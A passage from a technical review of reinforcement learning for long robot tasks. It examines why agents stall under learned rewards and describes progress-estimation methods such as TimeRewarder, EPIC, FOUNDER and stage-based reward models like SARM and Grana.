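Even an agent that knows most of the route may rarely reach the end. In a lock with 1,000 states, an agent that has learned every right action but still tries a random one on 1% of its steps finishes without a mistake in only about 0.7% of attempts, given that half of those random actions are wrong. The agent therefore collects very little data from the later states, and if it doesn't yet know the right actions there, it learns them slowly or never. Language-model training has a similar problem when every attempt in a group fails, because the learner then has no better attempt to imitate.

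### Shortening the horizon

Park and colleagues also removed exploration from four much harder tasks by using offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They gave the agents up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. In one task a robot arm had to move up to eight cubes, in two others it had to solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and in the last a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripted controllers produced the data by moving cubes, pressing buttons and visiting places at random. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and a program computed the reward by checking whether the agent had reached its goal.

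Four standard methods did poorly even with all the data. None ever completed the cube task. On the 20-button puzzle, the best of them succeeded 19% of the time, averaged over the five test goals. One method, IQL, reached one of those goals in 97% of attempts and never reached the other four.

The same methods generally did well on versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts, so the data were good enough. Making the network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not come close to solving all four. Eight other changes, including longer training and larger batches, mostly helped in the maze or not at all.

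Shortening the horizon helped much more. Park and colleagues shortened it for the value estimate by using the n-step target above, with n set to 25 or 50. They shortened it for the policy by having a high-level policy pick a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a low-level policy pick the actions to get there. Their method, SHARSA, does both. It proposes 32 subgoals that resemble what happened in the data, chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the data to reach it. The table gives success rates with a billion steps of data. SAC+BC is a standard value-learning method that also keeps the policy close to the data.

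| Task | Imitation | Imitation with subgoals | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with n-step target | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 20-button puzzle | 0% | 5% | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 0% | 4% | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 6% | 26% | 33% | 91% | 51% |

The puzzles and the maze mainly needed better value estimates, while the cube task needed subgoals. CRL, a standard method that does not bootstrap, reached 69% in the maze, though its results varied widely between runs. That score also suggests that bootstrapping was a large part of the problem there.

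The problem remains unsolved. SHARSA's success on the cube task fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million steps to a billion, and no method solved the hardest goal of the 24-button puzzle. The n-step target also credits an action with whatever happens in the data over the next n steps, so it works well only if short stretches of the data are close to optimal.

None of these agents used a learned reward, so the study doesn't measure how many stalls under learned rewards have this cause. It does show that standard learners can fail almost completely on tasks of a thousand steps or more, even with a perfect reward and plenty of data.

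### Robots that lacked the next step

Two studies from 2026 examined stalls directly. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two pretrained robot policies in simulated kitchens. One predicts the robot's actions along with video of what will happen next, and the other maps images and instructions directly to actions. They succeeded at single skills, such as opening a cabinet, 79% and 86% of the time, but often stopped partway through longer tasks. In one attempt at heating a mug, the robot picked up the mug and then completed no subgoal in 1,800 steps.

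Tao and colleagues counted a policy as stalled if no subgoal changed status for 320 steps. They collected 500 stalled states from failed attempts, restored the simulator to each one and let the same policy continue. With the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no progress in the next 320 steps.

Replacing the instruction for the whole task with one for the correct next step, such as turning on a particular burner, made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete the next subgoal. Rewording the original instruction made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step lowered task success. The policy evidently needed to be told which step came next.

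The increase was 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% of continuations to about 13%. Most of the stalls persisted, so *CoachSI* makes too strong a claim when it says that a single instruction resolves the stall. In the cases that recovered, the policy had the skill but failed to select it. In the rest, the robot may have got into a position from which its skills rarely work.

This experiment used no reward model. The video-predicting policy had learned from demonstrations, so a reward for waiting can't have caused its stalls. But a robot that stands idle at the right object looks just like one that a faulty reward has taught to hover.

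Tao and colleagues also collected successful attempts made with step-by-step instructions, relabelled them with the instruction for the whole task, and trained the policy on them. The policy's success rate without step-by-step instructions rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. Training on the same number of its own unaided successes raised the rate only to 51.9%. The part of the network that produces the robot's movements stayed fixed, so the improvement came from better predictions of what should happen next. This fits the result that imitation worked better with subgoals.

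### Planners that predicted progress

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given action. The agent has to push a block to match a goal image. At each step it searches for a short sequence of actions whose predicted outcome resembles the goal, carries out the first few and plans again. Its planning cost is the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal image, measured inside the network. This cost serves as a reward with the sign reversed.

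In 12 of 15 pushing settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls in which the block did not move. In the four settings that the researchers examined most closely, the model predicted during these stalls that each set of actions would lower the cost by 0.030 to 0.095, but actual progress was zero. The predicted reductions were large, given that successful attempts in one of those settings typically ended with a cost of about 0.02.

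The planner also started each search from its previous plan. Because nothing had moved, it found nearly the same plan again, and the agent drifted out and back without touching the block. A planner that sampled new plans at random kept the agent moving, but the block still didn't move in most failures.

Lee, Lee and Choi then tested what caused the stalls. At 101 stalled states, they tried 51 simple plans, such as moving in one direction and stopping, and computed each plan's cost from both the model's predictions and the simulator's true outcomes. With a T-shaped block, the model's predictions were too optimistic about staying put in 98% of the stalls. The search never missed a simple plan that had a lower predicted cost than staying and really was better, so it was not the cause. But in 45% of the stalls, none of the simple plans lowered the true cost by even 5%, so the objective was often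 unhelpful as well.

In a maze task, the agent also stopped, but the model predicted the result of staying put almost exactly. In at least 93% of these failures, some simple plans brought the agent closer to the goal, but none lowered the planning cost, even when the researchers computed it from real outcomes. These failures come from a fault in the objective, like a learned reward that drops halfway through a task.

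The remedy depended on this distinction. With the T-shaped block, starting each search from a random plan and training the model further on the planner's own attempts raised success from 53% to 76%. In the maze, random starts alone lowered success from 79% to 71%.

### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can start diagnosing a stalled agent by comparing the learned reward for waiting with the learned reward for finishing the task. The engineer restores the stalled state in a simulator and runs it forward twice, once with the agent waiting and once with a script or a person completing the task. If finishing earns more at the agent's own discount factor γ, the learner is more likely at fault. If waiting earns more, as in the toy drawer example, the reward is at fault, unless finishing earns more at a larger γ, in which case discounting is the cause. The test covers only the continuations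 that someone thought to try, so it can miss an exploit that earns more than either.

In a benchmark, the engineer can train the same learner on the true reward, with the same network, discount factor and amount of experience. If that agent stalls in the same place, a better learned reward may not help much. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent trained on the true score also stayed far below the expert. But if the true reward is sparse, the agent may fail because it lacks feedback that a good learned reward would have supplied, as in Enduro. Adding a hand-written potential to the true reward makes the comparison fairer.

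If an agent succeeds when trained on the true reward but stalls on the learned one, this suggests that the learned reward is at fault. The fault may be a wrong ranking of behaviours or a signal too flat to learn from, and the comparison doesn't show which. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that good behaviour doesn't prove a learned reward is right either. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent will choose A and look reliable until A becomes unavailable, and then it will choose C, the worst outcome.

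One test splits recorded runs into short and long windows, adds up the learned and true rewards in each, and measures how well the two totals correlate at each window length. Ibarz and colleagues used windows of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the totals correlate over long windows but not short ones, the learned reward probably arrives at the wrong time. If they correlate over short windows but not long ones, small errors are probably adding up in one direction.

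Comparing windows of equal length can't reveal a constant offset in the reward, just as comparing clips of equal length can't, so the test should include whole episodes of different lengths. In the loitering example, loitering had the higher learned return but finishing had the higher true return, so the correlation between learned and true return over whole episodes is negative. The recorded runs must also include the stalled behaviour, because runs from before the agent discovered an exploit can make a bad reward look good.

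**Value-order correlation.** If a model is supposed to estimate progress, its score should rise during a successful run. Value-order correlation measures this by ranking the frames of the run by score and comparing the ranking with the order in time. For T frames without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t} d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its position in time. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have two neighbours in the wrong order, which gives 0.9. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one −1.

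This measure requires only recordings of successful runs, not the true reward. But it ignores the size of each increase, so a model that gives 0.90 for touching the handle and 0.91 for opening the drawer can get a perfect result. A model that only counts frames also gets a perfect result, unless the frames are shuffled first. Failed runs are a useful check because the model's score should stop rising when progress stops.

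An agent can stall even when its reward is a perfect estimate of progress. In the corridor example, the level reward has a value-order correlation of 1 on a successful walk, yet the agent gets the most reward by stopping in cell 9.

**EPIC distance.** Gleave and colleagues introduced a way to compare two reward functions without training any policy, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by removing any potential-based shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for a step from state x, with the action and the next state drawn independently at random, and let c be the average of m over randomly drawn states. EPIC replaces the reward for each step with

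$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma c$$ Shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state by that state's potential, and the averages put the same amount back. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions, an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

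$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true return. R is the true reward, and K is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound ten times looser, so the same distance guarantees less on a long task.

EPIC can also miss the error that makes an agent loiter. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the distance ignores changes of scale, constant shifts and shaping. Gleave and colleagues assume that episodes never end, which makes a constant shift harmless. But in the loitering example, success ends the episode, and the faulty reward still has an EPIC distance of zero from the true reward unless the comparison includes steps in the finished state.

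EPIC also draws states independently, and states drawn this way rarely follow one another in reality. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing like this appears in a learned reward's training data, so its score there is arbitrary, and EPIC averages over many such scores. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of what can actually happen. In two simulated domains, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is unknown, so both methods can only compare one learned reward with another.

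The last test is to freeze the learned reward and train several new agents on it from scratch, each with a different random seed. If they all stop in the same place while agents trained on the true reward get past it, the learned reward is probably the cause. If they stop in different places, or some of them finish, exploration or unstable value estimates are more likely causes. A reward that worked for the original agent but fails for new ones probably depended on the narrow range of behaviour in its training data, as McKinney and colleagues found with HalfCheetah. However, a new agent may exploit errors in the frozen reward that continued feedback would have corrected, so its failure does not prove that the reward caused the original stall.

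## Learning progress from the order of video frames

Comparing short clips takes up people's time, and the resulting labels often reward an agent for being about to succeed. Recordings of successful attempts provide information with less human effort. In a video that ends with a drawer open, later frames are usually closer to completion than earlier ones, so a frame's position in the video can serve as a progress label. The simplest label for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, which gives 0.25 to a frame a quarter of the way through. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes time order as the most common automatic source of such labels.

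Another approach is to score how closely a frame resembles the goal. A vision-language model converts the camera image and the written instruction into two vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) plotted this reward along an optimal run of a robot opening a door. The reward reflected some of the progress but was noisy and matched the images poorly. Resemblance is also a weak guide in the drawer task, because a frame with the gripper at the handle of a closed drawer looks almost the same as one where the drawer has opened by a centimetre. Time labels can teach a model to tell these frames apart, because the closed drawer comes first in every successful video.

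### From embeddings to predicted distances

Early methods used the timing of video frames to train embeddings, the vectors that represent each image. Time-contrastive networks (2018) move the embeddings of neighbouring frames closer together and those of distant frames further apart. VIP (2022) adds a goal image and trains the embeddings so that the distance between a frame's embedding and the goal's reflects how much of the task remains.

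Liu and colleagues found a weakness in VIP's training objective, at least as its published code implements it. For a simple chain of N steps to the goal, they constructed embeddings with a loss of 1 − γᴺc, where c scales all the distances. Training can keep lowering this loss by increasing c, so it is not guaranteed to settle on useful values, though in practice it sometimes does.

Later methods predict time more directly. Rank2Reward (2024) predicts the order of two neighbouring frames. PROGRESSOR (2024) takes three frames and estimates where the middle one lies between the other two. GVL (2024) uses a pretrained vision-language model to put shuffled frames back in order. Liu and colleagues found the model's answers too inconsistent to serve as a good reward function.

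### How TimeRewarder works

Liu and colleagues' own method, TimeRewarder, predicts the temporal distance between any two frames, which is the number of steps from one to the other. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the training label is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a 101-frame video, moving from frame 20 to frame 21 is labeled 0.01, and moving from frame 60 back to frame 20 is labeled −0.4. The backward pairs serve as examples of failure. The videos never show an agent dropping a ball, but a video of a robot lifting a ball looks similar when played backward.

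Training favours short gaps because the reward will depend on neighbouring frames. It draws a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ, so about 19% of the sampled pairs in the 101-frame video are neighbours, compared with 2% if every pair were equally likely.

Liu and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins, and the network learns to predict a weight for each bin instead of a single distance. Each label puts weight on the two nearest bins so that their weighted average equals the true distance. A forward step of 0.01 lies between bins at about −0.05 and 0.05, so its label puts roughly 40% of the weight on the lower bin and 60% on the upper one. A backward step of the same size reverses these weights. The average of the bins, weighted by the network's predictions, is the predicted distance.

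To train an agent, Liu and colleagues freeze the network and apply it to each pair of consecutive camera images, o_t and o_{t+1}:

$$r_t = \hat d(o_t, o_{t+1}) + \alpha\, r_{\text{success}}(o_t)$$

The second term is a success signal, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Its weight α is ten times the largest progress reward in the agent's first 100 attempts, and the results were not sensitive to this choice.

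### What the experiments found

The main tests used ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, closing a window and putting a basketball into a basket. Agents practised each task for 200,000 steps, and every learned reward was paired with the same success signal. TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks. The alternatives included VIP, Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR and several methods that compare the agent's behaviour with the expert videos.

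TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks, although that reward uses exact positions. Liu and colleagues think the hand-written rewards give too little feedback before the gripper touches the object. If so, the result reflects that weakness as much as the strength of learning from video.

The experiments used deliberately varied starting positions for the robot and objects. This hurt methods that match an agent's video to an expert's, because those methods work best when both start from nearly the same position. The wider range is closer to real use, but the weak results of the matching methods may not carry over to settings with a fixed start.

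On new videos of successful runs, TimeRewarder's value-order correlation was higher than that of VIP and GVL. In a failed run at opening a window, the arm made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward rewarded this motion, but TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the arm interacted with the window. This comparison used one successful and one failed run from each of two tasks, so it shows that the difference can occur but not how often.

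Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Change | Where success fell clearly | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | Pushing a kettle with a stick, basketball | Failed grasps count as partial success |
| Uniform sampling of gaps | Pushing a kettle with a stick, opening a window | The model misses small changes between neighbouring frames |
| A single number instead of bins | Basketball, removing a nut from a peg | The estimate smooths over short, decisive movements |

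Videos of people helped when robot videos were scarce. On three tasks, success rates were low when the model was trained on only one simulated robot video or only 20 human videos, but substantially higher when it was trained on both. Adding the human videos to 100 robot videos made little difference.

The success signal was essential to these results. When Liu and colleagues removed it, no agent completed a task within 200,000 steps, although by the end the agents had begun to do parts of the tasks. They point out that 200,000 steps is very little training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agents would have finished with more training or stalled partway.

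### Can a loop still pay?

If a model predicted the training labels perfectly, an agent could not gain reward by going in loops. The labeled distance from frame 10 to frame 20 plus the distance from 20 to 30 equals the distance from 10 to 30, and going back to frame 10 subtracts the same amount. The rewards would therefore add up to 1 over a whole successful run and to zero over any loop.

The learned function is not guaranteed to follow this rule, because it combines the features of both images to produce each prediction and nothing in the network forces the predictions to be consistent with each other. It could give 0.01 each for going from view A to view B, from B to C, and from C back to A. An agent that goes round this loop for 1,000 steps earns 10 in progress reward, while finishing the task earns about 1. Penalizing each backward step by exactly the reward for the forward step would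 not remove the loop, because the agent never reverses a step. Zhang and colleagues mention a related weakness, that errors in local judgments can build up when a model adds the judgments together to estimate total progress.

An agent might also earn reward by standing still. TimeRewarder's training never pairs a frame with itself. Neighbouring frames, which can be nearly identical, are labelled 0.01 in one order and −0.01 in the other, so the prediction for standing still should be close to zero. But if it is 0.001 too high, an agent that stands still for 1,000 steps earns as much progress reward as it would for completing the whole task.

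The success signal limits the damage if the episode continues after success, because the agent then receives the bonus at every step while the task remains complete. If the episode ends at success, the agent gets the bonus only once, and a loop that averages a tenth of the largest early progress reward would match it after 100 steps.

If rewards are not discounted, an engineer can rule out profitable loops by giving each frame its own score and rewarding the change in that score, as in the corridor example. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of this. The first predicted a frame's position in the video from that frame alone, the second compared each frame with the first frame, and the third learned to put shuffled frames in order. All three did worse than predicting the distance between two frames. Their ten tasks were mostly single skills, and the longest had only a few stages, such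 as picking up a stick and then pushing a kettle with it. The comparison shows that predicting distances gives better guidance on such tasks, but a longer task gives an agent more time to find and repeat a loop.

### When two moments look the same

Time labels also assume that each moment of a task looks different from every other moment. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot opens a drawer, puts an object in and withdraws its hand. The hand looks the same when it reaches for the drawer, four steps from the end, as when it withdraws, one step from the end. A model that receives only the current image has to give the same answer for both moments, and the average of the two correct answers is 2.5.

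The effect on the reward is easy to work out if the agent earns the amount by which the predicted distance falls.

| Moment | True steps left | Predicted steps left | Reward for getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | – |
| Hand reaches for the drawer | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Next step | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Next step | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand withdraws | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

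The agent gets half of the total reward for reaching toward the drawer, and then a penalty for continuing. Finishing the task still has the higher return without discounting, but an agent that hasn't yet finished has only been penalized for leaving the drawer, so it may well stop there.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, tested an extreme case of repeated views. Their model, trained to monitor a robot's progress with t/T as the label, worked normally on a task of taking drinks. They then extended each training video by playing it backward after the original, so that every view appeared twice, with two labels that added up to 1. A model trained on the extended videos made predictions that had no correlation with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only when every moment of the video can be distinguished from the others.

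Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of recent frames as one remedy. The model could then distinguish reaching from withdrawing if the window included the moment when the robot put the object in the drawer. They did not test this, and they describe frequent back-and-forth motion as a current limitation of TimeRewarder. A short window would not be enough for a robot that packs several identical objects, because the second pick looks like the first and the event that distinguishes them may have happened minutes earlier.

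Giving a model memory does not guarantee that it will fit the labels either. The model that failed on the mirrored videos had a recurrent memory and received the step number as an input, so in principle it could have fitted them by counting steps.

A model may also estimate progress from elapsed time rather than from what has happened in the task. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines robot policies with memory on tasks that require a set number of repetitions. In the demonstrations for two such tasks, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% and 80% accuracy, roughly twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. A trained policy overestimated its progress after an interval in which nothing happened. Although the paper examines policies rather than reward functions, a progress model that learned the same shortcut would reward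 an agent for waiting.

A model can also represent several possible progress values instead of averaging them. *REMORA*, the method in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), predicts a probability distribution over progress and then selects one of its peaks. In the drawer example, such a distribution could have peaks at four steps and one step, with no probability at 2.5. The model still needs some information from earlier in the episode to select the right peak.

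### Travelling a long way

Walking and running repeat the same views more than most tasks do. Suppose a camera follows a walking robot against a plain background, so that only its stride is visible. The stride repeats every ten frames, and the training videos have 101 frames each and start at different points in the stride. If one frame shows one phase of the stride and another shows the next phase, the second frame could come 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91 frames after the first, or 9, 19 and so on up to 99 frames before it.

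TimeRewarder samples a gap of 11 frames one eleventh as often as a gap of 1, so every gap contributes the same amount to the average label. The ten forward gaps therefore cancel the ten backward gaps, and the model should learn to give about zero reward for each step of walking, however far the robot has come. A visible landmark would help, unlike a long corridor of identical doors.

Rewarding resemblance to a goal can be even worse for such tasks. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of reward with one based on temporal distance, using simulated walking and running robots. Their system learns a world model from recorded behaviour without rewards, then converts a written instruction or a short video into a goal state inside that model. One version rewarded the agent for the cosine similarity between its current state and the goal state. In the full version, the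 reward was the negative of the predicted number of steps to the goal, divided by the length of a training sequence.

The table gives average scores over six runs, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Walker, walk | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Walker, run | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Stickman, walk | 0.26 | 0.91 |
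| Stickman, run | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped, walk | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, run | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Walker, stand | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Stickman, stand | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Kitchen robot, turn on a burner | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With cosine similarity, the walking and running agents did well at first and then got worse as their learned return rose. By the end they copied the leg movements of running but stayed in place or crept forward. With temporal distance, the learned and true returns generally rose together. In the standing tasks, where copying the right pose is enough, the choice of measure made little difference for the walker, but temporal distance was much better for the stickman. Cosine similarity was better for the burner.

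Temporal distance alone did not improve results. When Wang and colleagues added it to GenRL, an earlier system that follows a sequence of target states, the average score over 19 tasks hardly changed (0.60 before and 0.59 after), and the score on the walker's walking task fell from 0.95 to 0.42. They attribute FOUNDER's results to combining temporal distance with a single goal state in a world model that keeps track of history.

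Temporal distance can help even though a stride repeats, perhaps because the world model's state reflects earlier frames as well as the current one. A robot holding a running pose and a robot at full speed can look alike in a single image. But getting from the pose to full speed takes several steps, so the predicted distance between their states can be greater than zero.

The reward is highest when the robot is in a running state, which is what these tasks require, but it doesn't measure how far the robot has travelled. For a delivery across a building, the goal state would also have to identify the destination. The training labels also cap the distance between two states at the length of one training sequence, and pairs from different recordings all get this maximum. If the destination is much further away than that, the predicted distance will be nearly the same along most of the route,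 and the agent will get little guidance. Wang and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly short-horizon and leave longer tasks to future work.

### When elapsed time is not progress

A time label can be wrong even if every moment looks different, because demonstrators slip, pause and work at different speeds. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-armed robot that flattens and folds clothes. In one recording, the robot smoothed a garment and then lost its grip, which wrinkled it again, but the label t/T kept rising.

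The problem is plain from the formula. Over H frames, the label increases by

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T}$$

wherever in the video those frames come from. In a 100-second recording, ten seconds of smoothing and ten seconds of undoing the work both count as 10% progress. A model trained on many videos can partly correct this, since most of them show wrinkled cloth before smooth cloth. If the same slip is common in the demonstrations, the model may learn to count it as part of the task.

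Retries create a similar error. *Event2Reward* (2026) includes a recording in which a robot must put objects into a white box. The robot repeatedly fails to grasp a fork before moving on, but the time label keeps rising during the failed attempts. A model trained on such labels can learn to treat another failed grasp as progress.

A pause in the video should harm TimeRewarder less than a model that labels single frames. If nothing in view changes, the same two images appear with a positive label in forward order and an equal negative label in backward order, so the labels average to zero. But if a shadow moves across the table during the pause, the model can use it to infer which frame came first, and may then reward an agent for waiting while the shadow moves.

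Differences in speed also change how much each part of the task is worth. Suppose one demonstrator takes 50 steps to reach the drawer handle and 50 to open the drawer, while another takes 150 and 50. The handle gets a label of 0.5 in the first video and 0.75 in the second. Zhang and colleagues also note that real progress is uneven, because a robot may spend a long time searching or aligning its gripper and then complete a major subgoal suddenly. If opening the drawer takes only 10 of 200 steps, it earns 5% of the progress reward. An agent that stops at the handle has already collected the other 95%, so it has little to gain from trying to open the drawer if attempts sometimes fail and lower the score.

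Zhao and colleagues try to correct the labels before training. For each frame, their method finds similar images in other recordings, takes the best match from each recording and averages their time labels. If a wrinkled garment appears at 0.6 in one recording because of a slip, but similar garments appear at 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 elsewhere, its new label is 0.4. The method uses only matches whose labels are within 0.3 of the original, so no label can change by more than 0.3.

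With 150 recordings, 98% of frames had a sufficiently similar match in another recording. After correction, 13.4% of frames were followed by a drop in progress of more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, whereas uncorrected labels can never fall. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with time, partly because of the limit on each change. The method finds apparent setbacks, but Zhao and colleagues had no direct measure of true progress, so they could not check how many were real.

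They then used the corrected labels to train a robot policy by imitation. They marked the 20% of frames with the greatest upcoming progress as good examples and set the trained policy to produce similar behaviour. It folded the garment in 142 of 180 attempts, compared with 131 of 180 for a policy trained without the marks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison didn't include a policy trained with marks from uncorrected time labels, so it doesn't show how much of any gain came from the correction. The method also depends on similar-looking frames having similar progress, so it cannot distinguish two moments that look the same and are close together in the recording.

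## Dividing tasks into stages and detecting setbacks

A single progress score for a long task doesn't show which phase the robot is in, although the phase determines what should happen next. The score also often keeps rising when the robot drops something or stops, if the model has learned only from successful videos, in which progress always rises.

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) illustrate both faults with a robot that assembles a model airplane. The robot places a wing, inserts a screw and tightens it with a drill. Reaching for the drill is progress if the screw is already in its hole and a mistake if it isn't. If the robot drops the screw, it loses its progress on the insertion, but the wing stays in place. A label based on elapsed time rises in all of these cases.

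In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) show how an agent can stall when one reward covers several stages. They trained simulated arms on four tasks of two or three stages each. With a single hand-written reward for the whole task, the arm opened a drawer in every test but never put the item in it. It opened a box in 96% of tests but never put a shoe inside. Policies trained on XIRL and GraphIRL, two rewards learned from video, completed none of the four tasks either.

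Giving each stage its own policy and hand-written reward raised average success to 49.0%, and using GORDON's learned rewards instead raised it to 74.4%. These averages cover five training runs per task with 16 test episodes each, and success on some tasks varied widely between runs. Protopapa and colleagues conclude that a single reward for a full long task is generally not enough.

However, dividing the task changed the learner as well as the reward. Each policy had only one stage to learn, which shortened its horizon, and a motion planner moved the arm back to a suitable position between stages. The comparison also did not include a single policy trained on GORDON's undivided reward. The comparison shows that dividing a task helps a great deal, but not how much of that is due to the reward.

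### A stage number plus progress within the stage

A stage-based reward model estimates which stage the robot is in and how much of that stage it has done. If stage j carries a share w_j of the task, and the shares add up to 1, then progress during stage k is

$$P_t = \sum_{j<k} w_j + w_k\,p_t$$

where p is the progress within the current stage, from 0 to 1. The finished stages keep their full shares whatever happens in the current one.

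For example, suppose a robot has to reach a drawer handle, open the drawer and put a cup inside. One demonstrator takes 50, 10 and 140 steps for the three stages, and a slower one takes 150, 10 and 140. The table compares elapsed-time labels with two ways of choosing the shares.

| Moment | Time label, fast video | Time label, slow video | Shares from average duration | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
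| Gripper at the handle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Drawer half open | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drawer open | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cup inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each stage-based score gives the open drawer the same value in both videos. Opening the drawer counts for only 4% of the task when shares are based on average duration, and for a third when every stage has an equal share. But equal shares depend on how someone divides the task into stages. Splitting the opening into gripping and pulling would raise its share from a third to a half.

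*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses the stage number to keep rewards higher in later stages than in earlier ones. For each stage, it trains a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The classifier's output is squashed to lie between −1 and 1, and the reward in stage k is k plus a third of that value. The reward per step is therefore between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2, so every state in stage 2 has a higher reward than any state in stage 1. Like the level reward in the corridor, this reward depends on the agent's position. If the episode ends at success, an agent may still collect more reward by staying in the last unfinished stage than by completing it.

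DrS relies on a program that can read the current stage from the simulator. REDS, introduced in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025), infers the stage from camera images instead. It matches the video to text descriptions of the subtasks and trains the reward by minimising its EPIC distance from a reward based on the subtask labels. In a later comparison, Cao and colleagues report that its predictions still change in steps, with little change between subtask boundaries. An agent in the middle of a stage therefore gets little guidance.

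### SARM and Grana

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to pick the current stage of a task from camera images and another to predict progress within that stage. Annotators divide each demonstration into named stages, and each stage's share of total progress is based on its average duration.

Researchers used SARM to teach a robot to fold T-shirts by weighted imitation. The more the predicted progress rose after a recorded action, the more weight the action got in training, so pauses and clumsy movements had less influence. The policy folded flattened shirts in 83% of attempts and crumpled ones in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation. But SARM's stage classifier works only for a fixed list of stages, so each new task needs a new classifier.

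Grana removes this restriction by taking the list of subtasks as text. A vision-language model looks at the images, picks the unfinished subtask from the list and predicts progress p on it. The K subtasks count equally, so total progress with k subtasks finished is (k + p)/K. Cao and colleagues pretrained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to long ones.

Their annotators mark where each subtask ends and when the robot performs poorly or loses progress, rather than scoring individual frames. A fixed rule turns these marks into a progress curve that rises 20 times as fast during normal movement as during poor movement. If inserting a screw takes 5 seconds of normal movement and 10 seconds of holding the screw out of line, the weighted total is 5 × 20 + 10 = 110, and the 10 poor seconds earn about 9% of the credit. A physical failure resets progress on the current subtask to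 zero.

In one airplane recording, the robot has finished six of the nine subtasks when it starts to insert the screw. Its first attempt lasts about 8 seconds and raises the total to 6.88/9, or 0.76. Then it loses the screw, and the total falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The total does not rise over the next 19 seconds, while the robot fetches the drill, holds it over the empty hole and puts it back. When the robot finally inserts the screw, the total rises to 7/9, or 0.78.

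A stage-based model can also pick the wrong stage. During adaptation, Grana therefore also learns to predict 1 when it wrongly picks a finished subtask and 0 when it wrongly picks a later one. If the insertion is half done, the right total is 6.5/9. Picking the next subtask gives 7/9 and picking the previous one gives 6/9, so either mistake puts the total off by half a subtask. The formula also assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. If the robot knocks off the wing while inserting the screw, the total is right only if the model goes back to the wing subtask.

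Cao and colleagues tested each model on five long assembly tasks. They adapted it with 15 labelled recordings per task, then measured its prediction error on 24 to 30 new ones. The errors below are measured in subtasks, so an error of 0.31 on the airplane is about 3% of that task. SARM2 is a multi-task version of SARM.

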